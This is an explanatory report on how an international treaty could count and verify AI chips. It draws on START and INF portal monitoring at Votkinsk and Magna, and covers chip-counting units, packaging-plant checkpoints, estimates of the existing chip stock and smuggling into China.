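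The choice of unit can change which of two states appears to have more compute. Suppose State A has 100,000 Nvidia H100s and State B has 50,000 B200s, which are a generation newer. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 2.3 times the speed of the H100. The B200 can draw 1,000 watts and the H100 700. The B200 can also work on 4-bit numbers, at about 9,000 trillion calculations per second, while the H100's shortest format is 8 bits, at about 1,979 trillion.

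| Unit | State A: 100,000 H100s | State B: 50,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 16-bit speed | 100,000 | about 114,000 |
| H100-equivalents, speed in each chip's shortest format | 100,000 | about 227,000 |
| Rated power of the chips | 70 megawatts | 50 megawatts |

State B has half as much compute as State A when counted in chips, but more than twice as much when measured by raw speed in the shortest number format. State B would therefore want a limit on chips or power, and State A would want one on performance. The last two rows on speed differ because developers cannot always use very short numbers. Those who can train a model with them get far more speed from a B200 than its 16-bit figure. For training runs, Scher and colleagues therefore count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of calculations, whichever is higher.

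A performance unit would work much like START's attribution of warheads. The parties could list every existing chip model with an agreed value, so that an inspector would only have to identify the model and count the chips. SALT II is a precedent for deciding when a revised model needs a new entry. It treated a missile as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from those of existing types.

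A manufacturer might also understate a new chip's speed, or limit it with software and remove the limit later. A counterpart to the 40% rule could assign the chip a minimum value based on features that are harder to disguise, such as its silicon area and manufacturing process. Negotiators could also borrow the assumption about launchers and count every server as holding as many chips as it has room for. Inspectors would not need to open each server, but owners of half-empty ones would object.

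The remaining candidate is the cluster, a group of chips that can work on one task. Scher and colleagues count chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Their draft requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of two eight-chip H100 servers would therefore not require monitoring, but a single eight-chip B200 server would, because it is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

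A cluster rule helps decide which groups of chips need attention, but like a cap on each site, it sets no national total, so it is a poor basis for a ceiling on dispersed compute. Power is little better, because a small site draws too little to stand out from the buildings around it. The best basis for a national ceiling is a count of chips weighted by performance, with power as a rough outside check on the large sites.

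### Stored chips and ordinary services

A chip in a box uses no power, but it can be in service soon after a technician installs it. SALT II counted launchers in reserve, in storage or under repair until their owner dismantled or destroyed them under agreed procedures. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, surplus and broken chips likewise count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

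START's separate allowance for spares might suit dispersed compute better. A state that expects to lose sites in an attack has a legitimate reason to hold replacements, and chips also fail in normal use. A chip can't run without a server, power and cooling, much as a missile can't fire without a launcher, so a small stock of spares adds little computing capacity if there are few empty places to install them. A treaty could cap spare chips at, for example, 5% of those installed, and limit empty server space as START limited spare launchers. But chips are small and easy to transport, so a rule that kept spares 100 kilometres from the nearest data centre would delay their use by little more than an hour.

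Counting rules are harder to write for chips in ordinary commercial use. START exempted some bombers that carried only non-nuclear weapons from its main ceilings, but it capped the number of exempt aircraft and required them to differ visibly from nuclear ones. It did not exempt missiles with conventional warheads. The same chips can run a model for customers during the day and train one at night, with no visible change. If a treaty exempted commercial chips, a state could put its whole reserve in commercial data centres.

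Restricting the connections between chips is one way to create a difference that inspectors can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but not access to the software. Each group could still train a small model by itself.

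Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited training run. The leftover share has to be very small. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days performed about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If inspectors could account for only 95% of that work, the remaining calculations, about 1.5 × 10²⁴, would exceed the 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues would allow for any single run. Across a hundred such sites, a hundred times as much would be unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds are harder to verify if they are small compared with the total amount of compute, because violations can fall within the margin of error.

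Counting every capable chip, regardless of its use, removes the need to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones. But the limit would have to be high enough to allow a country's normal commercial services, and a government could divert those chips to a prohibited project. Negotiators would have to decide how much potential diversion to accept, as START's negotiators did with spare missiles.

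### Better software and newer chips

START counted each warhead as one, regardless of its accuracy. Software can similarly improve chips without changing anything an inspector can see. If engineers raise a chip's actual speed from 40% to 60% of its rated speed, it does 50% more work. A count based on rated speed already allows for this because it treats every chip as running at its maximum, just as START treated every launcher as full.

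A fixed ceiling on compute does not account for better training methods, which produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations. If the calculations needed for a given capability halved every year, a state that stayed at its ceiling could do eight times as much with it after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would have to keep falling for this reason. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could lower thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Missile negotiators didn't need a way to keep lowering their limits, since a limit of 1,100 warheads meant much the same in 2001 as it had in 1991.

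New generations of chips weaken some ceilings faster than others. Suppose State A has 100,000 H100s, the most chips its ceiling allows, and replaces them all with B200s. Its compute rises to about 228,000 H100-equivalents while it remains in compliance. Under a ceiling of 70 megawatts of rated chip power, it could install 70,000 B200s, equal to about 159,000 H100s. Only a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would keep its compute from rising, by limiting it to about 44,000 B200s.

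That ceiling would stay the same, but State A could reach it with fewer than half as many chips, drawing 44 megawatts instead of 70. A hidden store of 1,000 chips would then add about 2.3% to State A's total, up from 1%.

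## Monitoring the missile plant at Votkinsk

START counted a missile once it left the plant that made it, so each side needed inspectors at the other's plants to see missiles leave. When the treaty took effect in December 1994, American inspectors had already been outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Ural region of Russia, for more than six years. They were first sent there under the 1987 INF Treaty, to check that the Soviet Union had stopped building a missile it had agreed to give up.

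### One plant, two missiles

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles' first stages looked similar from the outside, so the Soviet Union could have kept building SS-20s and shipped them in SS-25 canisters.

The two governments agreed on portal monitoring, in which foreign inspectors stay permanently beside a factory and check everything leaving it that is large enough to be an item limited by treaty. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one plant in the other's country, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agency later ran the American monitoring post.

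### The first inspectors

Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army brought a team of 19 to Votkinsk in early July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Five colleagues had been there since 21 June, surveying the site and arranging hotel rooms. The plant was 15 kilometres outside the city. The Americans had a compound of about a hectare, some 45 metres from the main exit, beside the railway line and road out of the plant.

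On the first day, Englund's inspectors began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watching every road vehicle and railcar that left. Each shift, day and night, had a duty officer and three inspectors at the portal. Inspectors always worked in pairs. They took measurements with Soviet escorts and interpreters present and recorded the results on forms that both sides had agreed on. At the end of each month they compiled a report in two originals, one for each government, so that both had the same record if they later disagreed about what had left the plant.

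The inspectors worked without most of their equipment for much of the first year. Contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company began arriving in mid-August, and within a month there were 23, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of cargo. By June the inspectors were using traffic lights, barrier gates, closed-circuit television and infrared sensors that traced the outline of passing vehicles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

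The post had 30 people and kept about four on watch at a time. Its nurse, Phyllis Sanders, who arrived in February 1991, also took shifts. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, she described watching the traffic for 12 hours at a stretch, several times a week. Anyone who wanted to leave the compound had to ask 24 hours ahead. Soviet officials often refused, and when they agreed they sent an escort.

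### The Soviet post in Utah

The Soviet Union set up its own post at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American intermediate-range missile that the treaty also banned. Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with a team of 22 on 2 July 1988 but delayed monitoring until 5 July because of the American national holiday.

Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the Hercules plant each week. Soviet inspectors watched all the outgoing ones. They could not search every delivery van, but the treaty required American officials to declare any vehicle big enough to carry something as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. Those vehicles left by a special road past the Soviet inspection area, where inspectors checked the load with a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. In December 1989 the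 two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres. The inspectors also walked the two-mile fence at random times.

The size threshold kept the burden on the factory tolerable, because most vehicles were too small to hold anything the treaty limited. It also protected the plant's other work from scrutiny, since inspectors had no reason to look inside a small van.

The Soviet team chose a site for its living quarters in nearby West Jordan, where the United States built an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court for 30 inspectors. The complex cost $1.6 million, about $53,000 per inspector, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to pay for it (Federation of American Scientists). Salaries, flights and monitoring equipment were additional costs.

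The Soviet post in Utah was probably less important as a check on cheating than the American post at Votkinsk, where the plant was still building a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. But the Utah post gave the Soviet Union some leverage. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the inspectors in Utah, and Englund and his fellow commander, Colonel George Connell, regularly visited Magna on trips home to see for themselves. Because each government had inspectors stationed at the other's plant, each had a practical reason to treat its guests well.

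### The CargoScan dispute

US inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a canister with a tape measure, but to check what was inside they relied on CargoScan, an X-ray system large enough to take a railcar. Inspectors attached a cable that pulled the railcar through the building, and the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which showed whether the missile was an SS-20. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until this system was working.

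That took until March 1990, some 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test the equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a detailed memorandum on how monitoring would work, including the requirements for CargoScan. Technicians installed the X-ray source in January, and American experts declared the system ready.

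In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety rules for the X-rays. They also worried that the powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal details of the missile's design, according to Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). The concern about design details probably also explains the objection to tape, since the Americans could study a stored image for as long as they liked. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered point by point, citing the treaty and the new memorandum, but did not persuade the Soviet officials.

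On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured it as usual, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet officials refused to move it into the scanning area. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments argued. Lifflander recalls that the Soviet guards laid their rifles on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around. The factory's fines from the Soviet defence ministry for late delivery had reached $27,000, and its officials asked, half joking, whether the Americans would help to pay.

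On the evening of 9 March the Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He then exercised a separate right to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages. The SS-20 had two, so the missile appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar left that night. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day, after the inspectors had measured them by hand.

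Three railcars had therefore left without a scan. The inspectors had seen the missile in the first one but had only outside measurements of the other two, which could not rule out an SS-20. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were already using the delays to argue that nobody could verify it. Lifflander writes that the United States still classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

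Small teams of officials from the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk going through the procedures with the people who ran the site. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning railcars.

The dispute lasted about a month and did not end the monitoring, in part because the inspectors had the right to open the canister instead of relying on the machine. Without that right, they would have had to hold the railcar indefinitely or let it go without knowing what was inside. The dispute also exposed a weakness in the American plan, which required Soviet officials to trust the machine's builders that it would not reveal the SS-25's design.

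### From a banned missile to a count

Under START, the inspectors at Votkinsk, now called monitors, had to count the SS-25s that they had let through since 1988. Article XI, paragraph 14, of the treaty text published by NTI allowed each side to watch the other's plants continuously "to confirm the number of ICBMs for mobile launchers of ICBMs produced". Plants that made only silo missiles had no monitors, presumably because satellites could count the silos.

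The treaty covered two plants besides Votkinsk. Pavlograd, in Ukraine, had assembled the SS-24, and the United States had assembled the Peacekeeper at the Thiokol company's site in Promontory, Utah. American monitoring at Pavlograd lasted only from January to May 1995. Russia's right to monitor Promontory ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile.

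| | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose at the gate | Detect banned intermediate-range missiles | Count permitted mobile ICBMs |
| Plants covered | Votkinsk; Magna | Votkinsk; Pavlograd; Promontory |
| Check on a canister declared to hold a permitted missile | Measurement, X-ray of the second stage and, in some cases, opening | Viewing and measurement from outside, and a record of its serial mark |
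| Monitoring at Votkinsk | July 1988 to May 2001 | January 1995 to 2009 |

The two treaties overlapped at Votkinsk for more than six years, so the parties had to agree on how to monitor the same gate under both.

START also specified the plant's physical layout. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required the host to fence the plant and to send everything large enough to hold a missile through a single portal, with no more than one rail line. The plant could have two other road exits, where monitors measured passing vehicles and the host sent any large ones to the portal. It could also have up to four doors for staff, none wider than a metre. The protocol barred open tunnels under the monitored strip around the fence. Monitors could walk that strip at any time, accompanied by an escort whom the host had to keep available day and night.

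Each side could install cameras, infrared beams, road sensors and barrier gates, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*. The Soviet list included a cable along the fence that signalled a break and its location, and the American list included video equipment that detected movement. The parties had to agree on each portal camera's fixed field of view, so neither side could turn a gate camera towards the plant.

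### Passing a missile through the gate

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 5 Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an escort from the host country told the monitors whether a large vehicle or container held a missile, and if so which type, at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. The escort then had to prove the declaration to the monitors' satisfaction.

If the escort declared a missile in a canister, the monitors looked inside the railcar, read the canister's serial mark and measured the canister at places the escort chose, but did not open it before it left. They repeated each measurement until two results were within 1% of each other, as the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required.

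If the escort declared that a canister was empty, the host had to take the contents out, X-ray them, or remove at least one end cap so that the monitors could see inside. The monitors could not demand X-rays, but Annex 5 let the host choose them to show that a container or canister held no missile. DTRA nevertheless describes START as not allowing X-ray imaging. For a vehicle that supposedly held no missile, the escort could have the monitors measure the space inside, weigh the vehicle or look in.

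The monitors inspected canisters declared empty more closely than those declared full. Every canister declared full added a missile to the host's total, so a state had little to gain by declaring an empty one full. A state that wanted an uncounted missile would have declared its canister empty. The change of purpose had removed most of the reason for the quarrel of 1990, because the monitors could now count missiles without learning anything about their design.

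Railcars sometimes had to leave through the portal just to turn round and go back in. The two governments later agreed that such a railcar could go out unchecked if the host gave 30 minutes' notice, two monitors stayed with it the whole time and nobody unloaded anything.

If a monitored plant began making large missiles that the limit on mobile spares did not cover, the host had to give 180 days' notice before the first one left. This gave the two sides time to agree on extra checks. The rule could matter at Votkinsk, which later produced both the SS-27 and the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

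### Staff and cost under START

The American post at Votkinsk never had more than 30 people, a mix of agency staff and contractors who served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time. START let each side keep up to 300 approved monitors on its list. A host could reject any monitor it found unacceptable, but it could reject a visiting inspector only for reasons such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion. Hosts probably had more freedom to reject monitors because monitors lived beside a secret plant for weeks.

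The host country paid for the fence and for direct telephone lines from the post to the inspecting country's embassy. The inspecting country paid for its power, water, building materials, site preparation and storage building.

By the middle of 2001, Russia had no legal basis for either of its monitoring posts in Utah, one of which had been operating and the other only permitted. Americans continued to monitor a Russian plant after Russian monitoring in the United States had stopped, until START ended in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the changes in the next treaty's verification rules partly to a desire to reduce cost and complexity.

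### Ways round the gate

A gate count is useful only if missiles have to pass through the gate. The simplest way to avoid the count would be to ship the parts separately and assemble them elsewhere. START's negotiators tried to prevent this by controlling the first-stage rocket motor, which is the largest part of a solid-fuel missile and one of the hardest to make in secret.

Article IV, paragraph 10, allowed these motors only at places that made, stored or tested them and at the plants that assembled mobile ICBMs. The parties had to list those places. Motors with the nozzle attached could be only at assembly plants and test sites. The nozzle is the shaped outlet that directs the exhaust, and a motor cannot propel a missile properly without it. Under Article V, paragraph 30, a motor with a nozzle could leave an assembly plant only as part of a complete first stage or a complete missile, both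 of which the monitors would count.

These rules gave intelligence agencies something to look for besides finished missiles. A satellite photograph of a first-stage motor at an unlisted depot would have been evidence of a violation, even if nobody could find the workshop where the motor was going.

The monitors enforced part of this at the gate. A motor with its nozzle is smaller than a complete missile, so it could have left in a vehicle below the normal size threshold. At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could use a separate size threshold up to five times a year to search vehicles for these motors. This rule covered the SS-24 and Peacekeeper plants but not SS-25 production at Votkinsk, perhaps because the SS-25 carried only one warhead, so a hidden one mattered less.

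START also provided for "suspect-site inspections" to confirm that a plant was not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival in the country and named the plant between 4 and 24 hours after they were due to land. The host had to stop removing anything large enough to hold a treaty-limited item within an hour of the time set for naming the plant. An hour would be too short to clear a production line, although the host would have known since the day before that some kind of inspection was coming.

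Suspect-site inspections were allowed only at three kinds of plant: those named in an annex to the treaty, unmonitored new plants that made missiles at least as large as the host's mobile ICBMs, and plants where monitoring had ended, unless the host had converted them into another kind of inspected facility. Pavlograd was in this last group after May 1995. These were sensible places to check, because a plant that already builds large missiles has the cranes, workers and rail links to assemble a mobile one. But the rule did not cover a secret plant at an undeclared site. During the INF talks, the United States had given up its demand for the right to inspect any site.

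The quotas also discouraged frequent suspect-site inspections. Each one counted against the 15 inspections a year that a side could use to check declared data at bases and other sites. A side could inspect the same suspect site no more than twice a year.

### What the gate count proves

The number of mobile missiles a state really has at any time is:

missiles held = declared starting stock + hidden starting stock + output of monitored plants + output of secret plants − missiles fired or destroyed

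Portal monitoring measures only the output of monitored plants, but it measures that very well. An SS-25 in its canister is more than 20 metres long and had to leave through one portal that people and cameras watched around the clock. A state could hardly have removed a missile unnoticed without cutting the fence or bribing a whole shift.

Suppose a state declares 300 missiles when monitoring starts. Over the next five years, monitors count 60 new ones leaving the plant, and inspectors confirm that the state has destroyed 40. Its declared stock should now be 320. If it hid 50 missiles before the monitors arrived, it actually has 370, even though every count at the gate was correct. It would also have 370 if a secret plant had built 50 after monitoring started.

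The early record of missiles leaving Votkinsk had a gap of several years. The SS-25 had entered service three years before Englund's team arrived in July 1988, and START's formal count began only in January 1995. Inspectors were already measuring the railcars between those dates, so the United States could have kept its own tally. For missiles that left before the inspectors arrived, it had to rely on Soviet declarations, inspections at bases and its own intelligence.

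A hidden stock from those years would have lost value slowly as it aged. The SS-25 stayed in service for nearly four decades, so a missile set aside in 1987 might have stayed usable for a long time if technicians could maintain it in secret. A secret plant would have been harder to sustain because it would have needed its own trained workers, a way to ship missiles unnoticed, and a steady supply of motors from factories whose output other governments were watching. The motor controls made such a plant harder to run and easier to expose, but the monitors at Votkinsk could not have known whether one existed.

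## Counting AI chips where they are made

Like the missile count at Votkinsk, a count of AI chips at the factory would miss any that were made elsewhere or hidden before the count began. AI chips would be much harder than missiles to make in secret, because they need larger plants and scarcer machines. Chips made before monitoring begins are a bigger problem, because owners already have millions in use and no treaty has ever required them to declare any.

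A good checkpoint for counting AI chips would be a production step that every AI chip has to go through, that handles little else, and that a cheat would find hard to repeat elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, chose what to monitor in a similar way. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, IAEA inspectors track uranium and plutonium largely because acquiring them is the hardest step in making a bomb.

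### From wafer to server

An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, a small rectangle of silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints dozens of these dies on each 12-inch wafer. The leading designs use what the industry calls 3- and 5-nanometre processes. TSMC has an estimated 85% to 95% of the world's capacity for these processes, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan. These fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines.

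Inspectors at a fab could count finished wafers, but most of the wafers would have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the advanced logic dies that year. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm took wafers for other products. Inspectors would have to separate the AI wafers from the rest, and might see designs belonging to companies the agreement did not concern.

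The second ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Inspectors could count the stacks and record their capacity. Because each model of AI chip needs a known amount of memory, the total capacity would limit how many AI chips anyone could build.

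A memory count could also reveal preparations that a count of finished chips would miss. In the last quarter of 2024, the estimated needs of the four big designers accounted for all but about 38% of the HBM supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. The remaining memory was worth nearly $3 billion, which at a typical price of $15 a gigabyte would buy enough for more than two million chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes each. Some of it probably went to other designers, and some may be an error in the estimates, but the memory makers' records could show how much.

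Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory on a single base. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's method, called CoWoS, and TSMC controls nearly all the capacity. At the end of 2025 it could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and industry analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The four big designers used over 90% of this capacity in 2025, so almost everything leaving a packaging line is an AI chip. Inspectors could count the finished packages and compare them with the dies and memory stacks that went in, allowing for scrap.

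The chips then go into servers. Nvidia's most popular current design is a rack that holds 72 chips. Racks are easier to count than chips, but many companies assemble servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in only about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, which left most assembly to firms such as Dell and Supermicro. Server plants would therefore be useful for a second check but poorly suited to the main count.

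### What a count at the packaging plant offers

Packaging is the closest equivalent to final assembly at Votkinsk. A state could try to package dies somewhere else, just as it could have shipped missile parts to a secret workshop, so inspectors would also need to track the dies and the memory. Scher and colleagues take this approach in their draft treaty, and suggest monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and every later step up to server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. They expect this to have little effect on the rest of the chip industry.

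Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. They also point out that only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist worldwide, so in the worst case governments could halt production. Missile assembly would have been easier to move to a secret site than chip production.

Counting chips where they are made suits dispersed compute mainly because the count is the same whether a state puts 100,000 chips in one building or in a thousand. It also does not reveal the chips' locations to an adversary. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for data centres partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and partly because secret sites may be hard to find. If every new chip passes through a monitored plant, inspectors need to search only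 for chips made before monitoring began.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors to fabs. The others would presumably rely on records from companies or governments. Those records might satisfy a government regulating its own industry, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them.

A count at the packaging plant produces a world total, but a treaty would probably limit the number of chips each state holds. A missile leaving the Soviet plant at Votkinsk belonged to the Soviet Union and stayed in the country. A chip packaged in Taiwan may belong to an American designer, go to a server maker in another country and end up in a data centre in a fourth. The parties would need a rule to assign each chip to a state and a register to track it to that state.

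That rule would be contentious. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Counting chips by location would put these under the host countries' limits, or under no limit if the hosts had not joined the treaty. Counting them by user would raise China's total by more than half, from the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside the country.

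### Factories outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would lack the symmetry of the posts at Votkinsk and in Utah, because the most important plants are in Taiwan and South Korea. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so it might refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a separate party, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at TSMC, its most valuable company. Both might accept neutral inspectors, but TSMC would still need to trust them not to leak its methods. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their finding of feasibility is technical and does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

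The United States has some influence over TSMC because American companies are its main AI customers. It could require those companies to buy only from plants that admit inspectors. But this rule would last only as long as they dominated demand, and China would have to rely on its rival to enforce it.

China is also building its own supply chain. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI chips added about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 180,000 in 2024. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before, though each has only about a quarter of an H100's rated speed. Together the two companies accounted for roughly 5% of the world's new AI compute in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

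SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes Cambricon's chips without EUV machines, using a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. A treaty that monitored only 3- and 5-nanometre fabs, or only fabs with EUV machines, would miss these chips. Defining AI chips by performance, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, would cover them, but only if inspectors could enter the Chinese plants. If China joined, monitors at those plants would give the other parties much of the access they needed, and China could demand comparable access abroad in return.

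If China stayed out, its output would be a growing and unmonitored share of the total. Chinese production has depended partly on imports, such as the TSMC logic dies and foreign HBM that Huawei has used. Controls on those imports could slow production but would not provide a count of the chips China makes.

Scher and colleagues also warn that a country could join an agreement, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. Unlike a hidden stock of chips, which is a one-time gain, a fab can keep producing for years. If states could not monitor production or stop smuggling, Scher and colleagues would fall back on a ban on making new AI chips. Even then, inspectors would need some access to fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making only other products.

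### The stock already sold

In START's first data exchange, each government listed weapons that it owned and had recorded in its own files. No government has a comparable list of AI chips, so the first declaration would have to draw on sales and company records.

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public attempt to count AI chips. By the end of 2025, the companies it tracks had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, over 10 million of them in 2025. Epoch's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. Epoch converts chips to H100 equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues' draft uses 16-bit numbers. The choice makes little difference for Nvidia's main chips.

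Most companies do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch estimates sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing its AI hardware revenue among the chip models on sale each quarter and then dividing each share by an estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the generation that includes the H100 and 3 million of the newer generation that includes the B200, excluding China. Epoch's estimates were 4.3 million for the older generation, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for the newer one, about 15% too low.

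Estimates for other companies are weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the whole stock were that uncertain, it could be between 13 million and 30 million H100-equivalents. The real range is probably narrower, because Nvidia's sales make up much of the total and errors in separate estimates partly cancel out. But Epoch leaves out smaller designers, which may account for up to a tenth of the world's AI compute, and does not subtract retired chips.

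Getting within 10% would therefore take more than public information. Governments could demand production records from packaging plants, shipment records from designers and inventories from buyers, and look for chips that appeared in one set but not another. Production records matter because sales records miss unsold chips. Cambricon reported making 127,673 units across all its products in 2025 and selling 117,436, or 8% fewer. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s, an improved version of the H100, at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch cites.

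Auditors could cover most of the world's AI compute by examining a few companies' books, though a rival government would also want to inspect some of the chips. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of this compute, and that Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers provided about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

Smaller owners are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies, although their total matches Epoch's count of H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

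Careful estimates of the number of AI chips in China differ widely. ChinaTalk's total, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, is some 60% higher than the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch. Part of the difference comes from small Chinese chip makers that Epoch does not track. If China declared 1.2 million, its declaration would exceed Epoch's estimate but seem suspiciously low compared with ChinaTalk's.

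### Smuggling

An AI chip is small enough to carry in a bag and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. American export controls have created a market for smuggled chips in China, and evidence from that market gives some idea of how many chips could go unregistered under a treaty.

ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation and estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. Its central estimate had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, the server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests that the number depends heavily on which smugglers the authorities catch.

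The amount of compute estimated to have been smuggled into China in 2025 equals about 3% of the AI compute sold worldwide that year and about a sixth of all the compute that ChinaTalk believes is in China. Over the two years, smuggling may have supplied as much compute as all of China's legal purchases of foreign chips since 2020.

All of these chips came from ordinary production lines, so a monitored packaging plant would have counted every one. Smuggling leaves the world total correct but makes the national totals wrong, because the register still lists the chips in the country they were smuggled from. Inspectors visiting the registered owner could find that 5,000 chips were missing, but they would not know which state had them, and the suspected state could deny having them.

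Smuggling under export controls is also an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. China has no obligation to stop smuggling that helps its own companies, but it would have one under a treaty. However, a treaty that limited visible chips would also make hidden ones more valuable to a government.

### How much a 10% error matters

Suppose the first declarations add up to 20 million H100-equivalents and the true total is 10% higher, so 2 million are missing from the register. If monitors count new production to within 1%, their error over a year like 2025 is about 100,000. The error in the starting stock would then be 20 times the error in a year's output.

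| Yardstick | Size in H100-equivalents | 2 million missing would equal |
|---|---|---|
| World sales in 2025 | just over 10 million | about ten weeks' sales |
| Illustrative national ceiling | 10 million | 20% of the ceiling, if one state held them all |
| Chips inside China, by ChinaTalk's estimate | about 1.8 million | more than the whole stock |
| Lower of two proposed bans on large clusters | about 10,000 | 200 clusters at the limit |
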